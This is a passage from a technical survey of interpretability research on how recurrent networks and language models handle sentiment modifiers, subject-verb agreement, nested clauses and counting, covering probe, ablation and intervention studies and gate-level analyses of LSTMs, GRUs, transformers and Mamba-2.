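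Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, came closer to a full mechanism on a related task. Their toy language had words worth −2 to 2, a modifier like "extremely" that doubled the next value, and a modifier like "not" that reversed the sign of the next four. They trained recurrent networks, including a GRU, to track the running sum. The GRU's states lay along a line that matched the direction of the output weights, and position on the line gave the total. Ordinary words moved the state along the line. "Not" pushed the state off the line for four words, and during that time each word changed the total in the opposite direction from usual. They found this mechanism by calculating how a small change in the input would change the next state, at points on and off the line. When they removed the part of that response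 in the "modifier" directions, the modifier stopped having an effect.

This account describes a running total, a mode, and how one acts on the other. It suggests how the arithmetic GRU might work but isn't direct evidence about it. "Not" applies to a fixed number of words, whereas a minus sign applies until its bracket closes and can be nested inside another. Training on the running sum also built the cumulative strategy into the task.

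The nearest modern counterpart to the original study uses a language model. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B expressions with three numbers and two operators, some with brackets, and analysed the 4,401 that it answered correctly. They applied the output layer to intermediate layers and found that, in 63.6% of cases, the value of the inner operation was the top prediction somewhere between layers 16 and 27. For 2 + 3 × 3, for instance, they looked for 9, which is the recursive result. They didn't test a cumulative alternative.

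Linear probes seemed to find the same value much earlier, right after the first layer, but this is weak evidence that the model had computed it by then. For two independent digits from 1 to 9, a weighted sum of the digits accounts for 88% of the variance in their product, so a probe that could identify the right pair would score highly even before the model multiplied them.

They did intervene, in two ways. Setting the first layer's attention output to zero made 95.7% of the answers wrong, which shows that the model depends on that layer but not what the layer does. In a more specific intervention, they swapped selected dimensions between the internal representations of the two operators to see whether the model would do the operations in the wrong order, so that 3 + 4 × 5 would give 35 instead of 23. This worked in multiple instances, though they give no overall success rate. They also chose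 the dimensions, out of thousands, by how much each one promoted the wrong answer. With that much choice, some set of dimensions might produce 35 without having anything to do with the order of operations.

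## Subject-verb agreement in an LSTM language model

Nobody intervened on the arithmetic GRU to check what the probes had found, but researchers did so with a larger network, an LSTM language model that Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and released in 2018. The model reads a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and two layers of 650 LSTM units each. The second layer takes the first layer's hidden state as input.

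They studied agreement between subject and verb. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to match "boy", not "cars", even though "cars" is closer. Linguists call a noun like "cars" an attractor. To test a language model, researchers feed it "The boy near the cars" and check whether it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet". Random guessing would score 50%. Linzen and colleagues made this a standard test for neural networks in 2016. The Wikipedia network was not trained on the test.

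Any solution has to store the subject's number, protect it from the nouns that come in between, and release it when the verb is due. It also has to track whether the verb is still to come, because that determines when to protect the number and when to release it. A simpler rule, matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence, also works on the example above, though matching it to the latest noun doesn't. Some researchers suspected that LSTMs owed part of their success to such rules. Accuracy on sentences like the example can't show whether this is true, so they examined the networks' internal workings.

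### Where the probes found number

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained ten linear probes to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. Each probe read one kind of activation in one layer: the hidden state, the memory cells, or one of the three sets of gates. The training set had 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and the probes learned from the activations at every word. For testing, the researchers sorted sentences by whether the network itself had preferred the right verb. These are the average accuracies over all the words of the test sentences:

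| Activations | First layer, network right | First layer, network wrong | Second layer, network right | Second layer, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| Memory cells | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| Forget gates | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| Input gates | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Output gates | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

Probes on the second layer are more accurate throughout, which makes sense because the output layer takes its input from it. The probes' accuracy also differs a lot between sentences the network got right and sentences it got wrong. It should differ little if the network ignored the information the probes were reading, so the difference suggests that the network uses that information. However, both the network and the probe could fail on a hard sentence for separate reasons.

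The gates' scores look high for components that only control the flow of information, and Hupkes, who worked on this study and describes it in her thesis, calls them somewhat surprising. But as in the arithmetic GRU, the gates should contain some trace of grammatical number whether or not the network uses it there, and probing can't show whether it does.

Giulianelli and colleagues asked whether the network stores the subject's number in the same format throughout the sentence. They used sentences with an attractor three words after the subject and the verb six words after the subject. They trained a separate probe on the second layer's memory cells for each position, then tested every probe at every position. On sentences that the network got right, probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked well on each other's positions, but probes trained at the subject or the verb did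 poorly elsewhere. So the network seems to use one code around the subject and another, more stable one between the subject and the verb. A researcher who trained a probe only at the subject and saw it fail three words later might wrongly conclude that the network no longer stored the number.

The probes were less accurate on sentences that the network got wrong, starting from the first two positions, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. Accuracy below chance means that the probes were detecting some information in the states, most likely the attractor's number, although Giulianelli and colleagues describe the states at that point as containing none.

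### Correcting the network at the subject

Since the trouble seemed to start at the subject, they tried to fix it there. They paused the network just after it had read the subject, applied the trained probes, and nudged the activations so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the right answer. For a linear probe with a logistic output, the nudge amounts to

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \eta\,(y - p)\,\mathbf{w}$$

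where $\mathbf{a}$ is the vector of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the probe's weights, $p$ is the probability the probe gives to "plural", $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and the step size $\eta$ was 0.5. If the probe is already confident and right, $y - p$ is close to 0 and almost nothing changes. After this one adjustment the network read the rest of the sentence as usual.

The correction raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the English test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the content words. There were only 41 original sentences, so the first increase amounts to three more right answers, 35 instead of 32. On the 369 nonsense sentences, the number of right answers rose from 261 to 279. This second increase is smaller in percentage terms but deserves more weight because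 it is based on many more sentences.

The correction had little effect on anything else. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unmodified network scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" (−5.70 versus −5.75). After the correction the scores were −6.44 and −5.69, and no other word's score moved by more than 0.03. The effect also lasted into later parts of the sentence, where probes on the gates became more accurate even though nobody had adjusted the gates directly.

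This is good evidence that the probes had found something the network uses. The experimenters supplied the right answer, so the correction is a test of the probe and not a way to improve a language model. The test would be more convincing if Giulianelli and colleagues had also reported the effects of a push towards the wrong number, which should make the network worse, and a push of the same size in a random direction, which should do nothing. The correction also adjusted the hidden states and memory cells of both layers, 2,600 values in all, so it provides very little evidence about which units matter.

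### Two units out of 1,300

A different group, with Hupkes again among its members, went looking for the units in the same network. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured agreement on sentences built from seven templates, with 600 sentences per condition. Two units stood out, numbers 776 and 988, both in the second layer. They were the only ones whose removal consistently brought accuracy to around chance in the hard conditions. A dash in this table means that accuracy fell by less than ten points:

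| Start of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car… | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars… | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boy near the cars kindly… | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boy openly and deliberately… | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| The boys near the cars… | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boys near the car… | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the car kindly… | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
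| The boys near Pat… | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately… | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Neither matters much when the verb directly follows the subject or when only one or two adverbs come between them. Lakretz and colleagues report that the key findings held in versions of the network trained from other random starting weights and with other settings.

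This is a second case, after the minus-scope unit in the arithmetic GRU, in which a single unit carries a variable that could have been spread across many units. The evidence is better here because the researchers changed the network, not just the probe.

### How the gates protect the number

Lakretz and colleagues wrote down what an ideal number unit would do and then compared it with recordings of 776 and 988. For the singular unit, 988, the ideal sequence runs as follows on "The boy near the cars greets":

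| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | Near 0, erasing the old contents | Near 1, because the subject is singular | Takes on the value for "singular" |
| near | Near 1 | Near 0 | Keeps the value |
| the | Near 1 | Near 0 | Keeps the value |
| cars | Near 1 | Near 0, so "cars" can't get in | Keeps the value |

The output gate has to be open after "cars", because the network predicts the verb at that point. If the subject is "boys", the input gate of unit 988 stays shut and the cell stays near zero. The plural unit, 776, works the same way with singular and plural swapped.

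The recordings matched this scheme with one exception. The input gate doesn't close completely at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. (In "the boy scouts", for instance, a unit that had shut its gate after "boy" would have stored the wrong number.)

Each unit stores only one grammatical number, which also explains why ablating it lowers agreement accuracy for that number but not the other. After "boys", unit 988 already holds a value close to zero, so setting it to zero changes little.

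The stored number affects the choice of verb through the units' weights to the output layer. Both units signal their number with a negative value. Each unit's weights to singular verbs have the opposite sign from its weights to plural verbs, so a negative value from unit 988 raises the probability of "greets" and lowers that of "greet", while a negative value from unit 776 does the reverse. The weights of units that Lakretz and colleagues picked arbitrarily for comparison don't separate singular from plural verbs in this way.

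This account also explains why some of the gates carry number. The input gates of the two units open for one number and not for the other, so at the subject, the network uses the information that Giulianelli and colleagues decoded, at least in these two gates. It may not use that information in the other 648 input gates in the layer.

### What single ablations missed

The network still handled easy sentences without unit 776 or 988, so something else must carry grammatical number over short distances. Ablating units one by one couldn't find it. If ten units carry it together, removing any one of them does little damage, and testing just the pairs in a network of 1,300 units would take 844,350 experiments.

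Lakretz and colleagues therefore returned to probes. They trained a linear model to read the subject's number from the memory cells when the subject appears, leaving out the two known units, 776 and 988. They then tested it on later words in sentences like "The boy near the cars". They measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of singular from plural, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for getting every case backwards. The score started high, stayed fairly high for a few words, and dropped to 0 around the second noun, when the rest of the network held the number of "cars". The same test on either of the two units alone gave high scores throughout.

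They then found ten units in the second layer that behave this way individually and have the same kind of split output weights as the two long-range units. Each one encodes the number of the most recent noun. Ablating all ten together hurt agreement on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten.

Finding these units therefore took both probing and ablation. Probes could decode number from every component of the second layer, so they alone gave no reason to single out units 776 and 988. Ablating single units identified those two but missed the ten units that back each other up. A probe located those ten, and ablating them as a group confirmed the result.

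The ten short-range units also help explain the network's mistakes. After "The boy near the cars", they hold "plural" while unit 988 holds "singular", and both feed the output layer. Hupkes compared the activity of the two long-range units on sentences the network got right and sentences it got wrong. On the template sentences it was virtually identical, so the long-range units held the correct number even when the network's answer was wrong. The short-range units presumably outweighed them. On more varied sentences from Wikipedia, the long-range units behaved differently before a wrong answer, mostly in their forget and output gates. This fits Giulianelli and colleagues' finding that errors in natural sentences can begin early. Nobody has measured how often each kind of failure occurs.

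### A signal for when to remember

To produce the gate sequence, the gates of units 776 and 988 need some signal that the sentence is still between subject and verb.

To probe for sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues chose syntactic depth as the target variable. This is the number of phrases still open at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depths are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3 and 4. Depth tends to grow as a sentence goes on, so a probe could score well using position alone. To prevent that, they sampled 4,033 words so that every combination of depth (3 to 8) and position (7th to 12th word) was equally common. A linear regression on the hidden state accounted for 85% of the variance in depth.

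A few units had unusually large weights in this regression. In most conditions, removing all of them together hurt agreement across an intervening noun significantly more than removing random groups of the same size. (For plural subjects with a singular attractor, the effect just missed significance in one template, at p = 0.052.) Most of these units had no interpretable pattern. The exception was unit 1150. Its activity rises after the subject, stays high until the main verb even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, and then drops abruptly.

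A unit whose activity continues past an embedded verb and drops at the main verb is evidence against the first-noun rule, because a network that relied only on that rule would not need one. The accuracy figures can't exclude the rule, because the subject is the first noun in all seven templates.

Every unit in the layer sends a weighted input to each gate of the number units, 776 and 988. Lakretz and colleagues compared these inputs after scaling each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity. Unit 1150's weights to the two forget gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean, and its weights to the two input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number and keeps new nouns from overwriting it. Lakretz and colleagues call this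 signal a "remember flag". When unit 1150 turns negative at the end of the dependency, the same weights push the gates the other way, and the signal becomes an "update flag".

The two number units also inhibit each other. The weights between them are positive, but both units output negative values when active, so whichever one is active tends to close the other's gates.

This is the most complete link between an algorithm and individual parts in any of the founding studies, running from a step in the procedure to a unit and from the unit to specific weights. However, the effect of unit 1150 on the number units' gates is untested. Removing unit 1150 alone didn't consistently reduce accuracy to chance, whereas removing either number unit did, and Lakretz and colleagues don't report what happened inside the number units without it. They could have tested the account by forcing unit 1150 to a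 negative value just as the network reads "cars", which should open the number units' gates and let the wrong number in.

The probe's target variable was depth, the number of open phrases, but Lakretz and colleagues read unit 1150 as a sign that the subject's verb hasn't appeared yet. In the example above, depth climbs from 3 at the subject to 6 just before the verb and drops to 2 at the verb, much as the unit's activity rises and drops. Depth was close enough to what the unit tracks for the probe to put the right unit on a short list, and the researchers found out what the unit does by looking at its activity on well-chosen sentences.

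### Predicting errors on nested sentences

A mechanism that can store only one grammatical number should fail when a sentence requires two at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, published in *Cognition* in 2021. They switched from English to Italian, partly because the Italian network of Gulordava and colleagues handles nested sentences better, and partly because English plural verbs have the same form as the infinitive, which makes them far more common than singular ones.

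To check whether Italian networks learn the same mechanism, they first trained 19 more networks from different random starting weights. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, removing the two most important units reduced average accuracy to chance, and removing more reduced it to around 10%. Of the 20 networks, 19 showed the gate pattern found in English. Seven of those used a single unit for both singular and plural, positive for one and negative for the other, whereas the English network has a separate unit for each. The networks therefore nearly always used the same procedure but divided it among their units differently. Gender agreement between nouns and adjectives relied on similarly few units.

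The nesting test used four constructions, given here in translation. The results are for sentences whose two subjects differ in number:

| Construction | Example | Network at the second subject's verb | People at the same verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other, short | The son says that **the boy loves**… | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| One after the other, long | The son says that **the friend** next to the boy **knows**… | Almost no errors | Few errors |
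| Nested, short | The son that **the boy observes** avoids… | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors than at the outer verb |
| Nested, long | The son that **the girl** next to the fathers **loves** avoids… | Worse than chance | More errors than at the outer verb, but slightly better than chance |

In the first two constructions, the number unit finishes with one subject before the next one arrives. Its recorded activity returns to baseline after "says" and rises again at the second subject. In the nested constructions, it holds the number of "son" until "avoids" and doesn't respond to the inner subject. The short-range units can still handle "the boy observes", because no other noun comes between the subject and verb, but they can't handle "the girl next to the fathers loves". The network did better than chance at the outer verb in both nested constructions, even though that verb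 is further from its subject than the inner verb is.

If the network had simply lost the inner subject's number, it would have scored about 50%, but it scored below chance. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network usually applied the outer subject's number to the inner verb.

The attractor complicates this reading. The main analysis used only sentences with a plural attractor. When the outer subject is also plural and the inner one is singular, the long-range unit and the short-range units both hold the wrong number, and either could cause the error. But the network makes hardly any errors on the second construction, which has the same attractor, so the attractor alone is evidently not enough to cause errors when the long-range unit is free.

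Sixty-one Italian-speaking students read sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a violation. If people also have a small store for grammatical number, they should make more errors at the inner verb than at the outer one, and they did. They should also do worse at the inner verb when its subject is further away. They did make somewhat more errors there, but the effect of mismatched subjects was not significantly larger, so the second prediction failed. The paper suggests that people may hold two numbers and would fail at three, in which case they would differ from the network only in capacity.

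The comparison with chance is less reliable than the comparison between verbs. The network chose between two verb forms, while the students had to notice a wrong form, and a student who tends to accept sentences will miss more violations. The students also got feedback after every sentence, and practice seems to matter in this task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes Lampinen's finding that people are near chance the first few times they meet difficult structures, even after training.

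The successful prediction supports the mechanism less strongly than it first seemed to, because networks without memory cells fail in the same place. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested an English version of the task on four sizes of GPT-2, a family of transformers from 2019. The largest was close to perfect on short nested sentences. Adding three words, such as "near the cabinets" in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are…", pushed all four models below chance at the inner verb when a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. The English LSTM fell below chance there and also in the reverse case, a plural subject between two singular nouns. The two-unit mechanism correctly predicts the LSTM's failure, but the mechanism can't be inferred from the failure alone,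 so the case for it depends on the recordings and ablations.

### Singular by default

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, examined the same English network with a different method and concluded that singular is the network's default and only plural requires evidence. This differs from the account so far, in which the network stores singular and plural in the same way.

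Their method, contextual decomposition, needs no probe. It splits every activation into two parts that add up to the original, one from a chosen source, such as the word "boys", and one from everything else. It then carries both parts through the LSTM's equations to the output. Sums are easy to split. For the squashing functions in the gates, the method averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added. For products, such as a gate multiplied by a stored value, the researcher has to decide which part to assign the result to.

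One possible source is the set of learned offsets, the constants $\mathbf{b}$ in the equations for the gates and the proposed values, which are the same whatever the network reads. Jumelet and colleagues worked out which verb the network would choose from the subject alone, from the offsets alone, and from the subject without any help from the offsets:

| Start of sentence | Whole network | Subject only | Offsets only | Subject without offsets |
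|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car… | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| The boy near the cars… | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| The boys near the car… | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| The boys near the cars… | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The offsets by themselves nearly always produce a singular verb. The subject is both necessary and sufficient for a plural one. Frequency doesn't explain the singular default, because the plural forms of the test verbs occurred more than five times as often in the training text as the singular forms. Pronouns show a similar default, with "he" produced unless there is evidence for "she", but "he" is also the more frequent form.

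The default account explains several of the ablation results. When the attractor is also singular, the network can do without unit 988, since nothing in the sentence suggests a plural. It needs unit 776 even when every noun is plural, because the singular default then favors the wrong verb. After losing their number units, the Italian networks chose singular verbs rather than guessing at random. The account may also explain why "The boy near the cars" is harder for the intact network than "The boys near the car". Lakretz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the network falls back on the more frequent plural forms. On the default account, the first phrase is harder because "cars" is evidence for a plural verb, while "car" gives the network little evidence for either number.

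But if singular were only a default, it's hard to see why the network would have a unit for storing it, or why removing that unit would lower accuracy by 33 points when a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. Removing it also shouldn't matter in "The boy openly and deliberately…", which has no other noun, yet accuracy there drops from 98.7% to 82%.

Jumelet and colleagues' results suggest that singular nouns do carry evidence of their own. The output layer also has offsets, which favour plural verbs. Without these or the other offsets, the subject alone gives the right singular verb 88.7% of the time when the attractor is singular and 83.5% when it is plural.

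The size of the default also depends on how the method divides credit, so the numbers don't measure a fixed property of the network. In an alternative version that always counts the offsets first, the last column's figures for singular subjects are about 15% instead of 60% to 73%, though the asymmetry between singular and plural remains.

Both accounts could be right, because the offsets-only calculation includes offsets that pass through gates, and the words of the sentence help to open and close those gates. Suppose "boy" opens the input gate of unit 988 and the value that enters the cell comes largely from an offset. Lakretz and colleagues would say that the unit has stored "singular", while contextual decomposition would attribute that value to the offset. Checking the offset in unit 988's proposed value would show whether this happens, but neither group reports that offset.

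### Agreement in transformers

Transformers have no gates or memory cells to carry the subject's number to the verb. They use attention heads, which copy information directly from one word's position to another's. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) showed that the transformer BERT encodes subject number linearly, first at the subject and by the final layer at the verb, and that changing this encoding changes the verb form predictably. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traced the signal in a Gemma model to a single attention head. In both English and Spanish, this head writes the subject's number along one direction in the model's activations, which later units read. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and found that they partly share the heads involved, with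 the most sharing among languages that mark person and number on the verb.

A similar default also appears in Pythia-70m, a small language model. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) could switch the model's verbs between singular and plural by adding or removing internal features for "plural", while features for "singular" had less effect. They found similar results in two larger models.

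Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, also found a very small circuit in the fully trained Pythia-1b, where 18 units and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal. The model had learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, but it then used many more units and two different heads. Its accuracy stayed roughly level afterward while the circuit changed.

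## Counting in LSTMs and GRUs

In the agreement studies, researchers found the number units first and then worked out how the gates protected them. With counting, they could start from the equations of a gated network, which determine the gate settings an exact counter needs. Some networks can't have those settings, so researchers can rule out some implementations before training a probe.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, made this argument for strings of the form $a^nb^n$, meaning some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. Their candidate algorithm is a counter machine, a finite-state machine with one or more counters that it can raise by one, lower by one, reset or leave alone. The only thing it can check about a counter is whether it is at zero. One counter is enough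 for $a^nb^n$. For $a^nb^nc^n$ the machine needs two, and each b lowers the first and raises the second.

### One memory cell as a counter

When the forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are both 1, the LSTM's memory cell update reduces to $c_t = c_{t-1} + \tilde{c}_t$. The proposed value $\tilde{c}_t$ is the output of a tanh, so a large positive weight from "a" and a large negative weight from "b" bring it to almost exactly +1 and −1, respectively. The cell then goes up by one at every "a" and down by one at every "b". Setting the input gate to 0 while the forget gate stays at 1 holds the count, and setting both gates to 0 resets it.

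Each of these settings is at the end of a gate's range, so the weights must be large but don't have to be precise. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built such an LSTM by hand, with offsets of 127 in the input and forget gates. The logistic function of 127 differs from 1 by about $10^{-55}$.

Here is the counter cell on aaabbb, next to a GRU unit that gets the same proposed values and has its update gate fixed at 0.5:

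| Symbol | Proposed value | LSTM cell | Tanh of LSTM cell | GRU unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.500 |
| a | +1 | 2 | 0.964 | 0.750 |
| a | +1 | 3 | 0.995 | 0.875 |
| b | −1 | 2 | 0.964 | −0.063 |
| b | −1 | 1 | 0.762 | −0.531 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.766 |

The LSTM cell returns to 0 after the last b. The network also has to store whether a b has appeared, because ababab returns the cell to 0 too. The GRU unit drops below 0 at the first b.

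### Why a GRU unit runs out of room

Rearranging the GRU's last equation gives the size of each step:

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = (1-z_t)(\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$$

The step depends on the unit's current value. Near the top of the range, a proposed value of +1 barely moves the unit, but −1 moves it a long way, as in the table.

A GRU could compensate by adjusting the update gate. If each a should add 0.1 and the proposed value is +1, $1-z_t$ has to be 0.1 at a count of zero, 0.2 at a count of five and 1 at a count of nine. At a count of ten the unit has reached 1 and can't go any higher. Smaller steps would allow more counts, but the range is still limited, and the gate has to take a precise intermediate value at every step. Weiss and colleagues therefore expected GRUs to learn to count about as far as training required and not much further. They also point out that an LSTM loses its counter if its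 input and forget gates are tied so that $i_t = 1 - f_t$.

*On the Computational Power of RNNs* proves that finite-precision GRUs are exactly as powerful as finite-state machines, which agrees with Weiss and colleagues. It also proves this for simple networks with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise), but Weiss and colleagues class those networks as counters. The two papers presumably mean different things by "finite precision". If each unit can take only a fixed, finite set of values, any recurrent network, including an LSTM, has finitely many states. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an LSTM cell that counts in ones gets stuck at 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes the stored number. A GRU unit has about two billion 32-bit numbers to use between −1 and 1, so it isn't short of distinct values. In practice, the difference is that an LSTM can count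 with its gates fully open, whereas a GRU needs finely tuned gates.

### What the equations predict about probes

In the exact counter, the input and forget gates stay at 1 for every letter, so they contain no information about the count. If a probe could read the count from those gates, the network would have to be using a mechanism other than the exact counter.

A probe for the count should read the memory cells, because the hidden state, too, is a poor place to look. In Lan and colleagues' network, the output gate of the counter cell opens only at b's, so the hidden state has no trace of the count while the network reads the a's. Even when the gate is open, the count passes through a tanh, which in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1 for both 10 and 1,000.

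A GRU's equations prevent a single unit from counting without limit, but they allow it to count within a limited range. The GRUs trained on arithmetic could keep a running total because the sum of nine numbers between −10 and 10 is always between −90 and 90.

Counters also can't replace a stack. To recognise palindromes, a network has to store the whole first half of the string, and there are $2^m$ possible first halves of $m$ letters, each a or b. Weiss and colleagues show that a machine with $|Q|$ states and $k$ counters can be in at most $|Q|(2m+1)^k$ different configurations after $m$ letters. With three states and one counter, that is at most 63 configurations after ten letters, but there are 1,024 possible strings, so some different strings must leave the machine in the same configuration.

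### What training produced

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units each to tell correct strings from incorrect ones:

| | $a^nb^n$, trained up to n = 100 | $a^nb^nc^n$, trained up to n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM makes its first reported errors | Above n = 256 | Above n = 100 |
| LSTM rejects correct strings | Above n = 256 | Above n = 120 |
| GRU makes its first reported errors | Above n = 38 | At n = 9 |
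| GRU rejects correct strings | Above n = 198 | Above n = 63 |
| LSTM accuracy on random test strings | 100% | 98.6% |
| GRU accuracy on random test strings | 87.0% | 86.9% |

The GRU's early errors were wrong acceptances. For n above 38, it accepted strings with one b too many.

The recordings match the derivation. On 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, the value of one LSTM cell rises steadily and then falls. On $a^{100}b^{100}c^{100}$, two cells count, as in the two-counter machine. In the GRU for $a^nb^n$, a few units may be counting within a limited range, but they become erratic about 1,750 letters into the long string. The other GRU's recordings are even harder to interpret.

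Weiss and colleagues trained no probe and made no intervention, but the LSTM's errors partly substitute for these. If the count ends slightly too high, the network should require one more b, and above n = 256 it does start accepting $a^nb^{n+1}$ instead of $a^nb^n$. A direct test would be to add 1 to the counter cell halfway through a short string and see whether the network makes the same mistake.

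### Length units in translation and language models

Neural translation models usually produce translations of a reasonable length, although nobody trains them to count. To find out why, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, used regression to predict length from the memory cells of an LSTM translation model. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, report that this search found no single unit related to length.

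Even a good regression score wouldn't have been enough to show counting, because any cell that drifts steadily through a sentence will predict the number of words read, whether or not the network uses it. A cell that moved one way during reading and back during writing would be better evidence, because it would behave like the counter for $a^nb^n$, with the original words as the a's and the translated words as the b's. The most direct test is to change the units' values and see whether the output gets longer or shorter.

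Moon and colleagues ran that kind of test on transformers. They first trained a small non-linear network to predict how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model had written so far. The network accounted for up to 99% of the variance when it read the attention output of the second layer of Llama-2-7B. This is not very surprising, because transformers receive position information and don't have to count. Moon and colleagues then multiplied the most predictive units by a constant while a model wrote summaries. Negative constants made the summaries longer, while positive constants made them shorter only when the prompt gave detailed length requirements. Scaling the least predictive units changed little.

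### Why learned counters drift

A gate's value approaches 1 without reaching it, and in a counter these small errors add up. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that increases by 0.99 for each "a" and decreases by 0.98 for each "b". After 100 of each, it holds 1 instead of 0.

A leaky forget gate has the opposite effect. If each step adds or subtracts exactly 1 but the forget gate is at 0.999, the cell holds 95.2 after 100 a's and returns to zero after about 91 b's instead of 100. Counting therefore requires a forget gate far closer to 1 than keeping track of singular or plural across a few words does.

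El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, measured the drift on balanced brackets, where an opening bracket adds one and a closing bracket subtracts one. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) had reported perfect accuracy on this task for LSTMs with a single cell. El-Naggar and colleagues trained ten such LSTMs on sequences of up to 50 brackets. The LSTMs were almost perfect on sequences of up to 100, but none got a single sequence of 1,000 completely right. On average the first error came at position 917, compared with 473 for single-unit GRUs. In a cursory check, the researchers found few LSTMs in which any gate or proposed value had saturated, i.e. reached the end of its range.

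The errors also occurred where the equations predict. On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, as a counter would if it reached zero too early. Most GRUs failed soon after the first closing bracket, where a GRU unit near the top of its range takes its largest steps down.

More training doesn't seem to fix this. One reason is that the slope of the logistic function shrinks as a gate approaches 1 (at 0.999 it's only about 0.001), so training has less effect on the gate. Lan and colleagues found another reason in the training objective. They trained 3-unit LSTMs in 3,360 configurations, including different training set sizes. The best network, whose training strings went up to n = 21, was correct up to n = 72 and then started accepting strings with one b too few. Its prediction loss on the training data was practically the same as that of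 the hand-built counter, so exact counting would have barely reduced the loss. Common penalties on large weights also work against the exact counter, which needs large weights. An objective that penalised the number of bits needed to write down the weights favoured the exact counter, but gradient descent can't optimise it directly.

LSTMs with similar losses can have quite different counters. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) found that LSTMs trained on $a^nb^nc^n$ from different starting weights reached similar losses but generalised to different lengths. In larger networks, several units counted together, so a search for a single cell that holds the count by itself could fail.

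High accuracy isn't good evidence of counting either. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For $a^nb^nc^n$, average accuracy was 99.3% when the incorrect strings were random, but 74.4% when they were near misses such as $a^{n-1}b^{n+1}c^n$. LSTMs with random, frozen weights and only a trained output layer scored 93.1% and 74.5% on the same tests. So on near misses, the fully trained LSTMs did no better on average than those with frozen weights, although the best fully trained one reached 87.5%.

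### Tied gates in newer recurrent models

The same reasoning applies to recent recurrent designs that compete with transformers. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites three of them in terms of input and forget gates. xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, computes the two gates separately. Mamba-2 computes both from the same quantity, and Hartl and colleagues predicted that it would count badly, as a GRU does.

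In their equations for Mamba-2, the forget gate works out to

$$f_t = e^{-a\,i_t}$$

where $a$ is a learned constant that can't be negative. Writing something new therefore always erases some of the old contents, unless $a$ is 0. With $a = 0.001$ and an input gate of 1, the forget gate is at 0.999, which is the leaky counter from the example above. So Mamba-2 isn't barred from counting in the way a GRU unit is, since its memory has no ceiling at 1, but it would have to learn a value of $a$ very close to 0.

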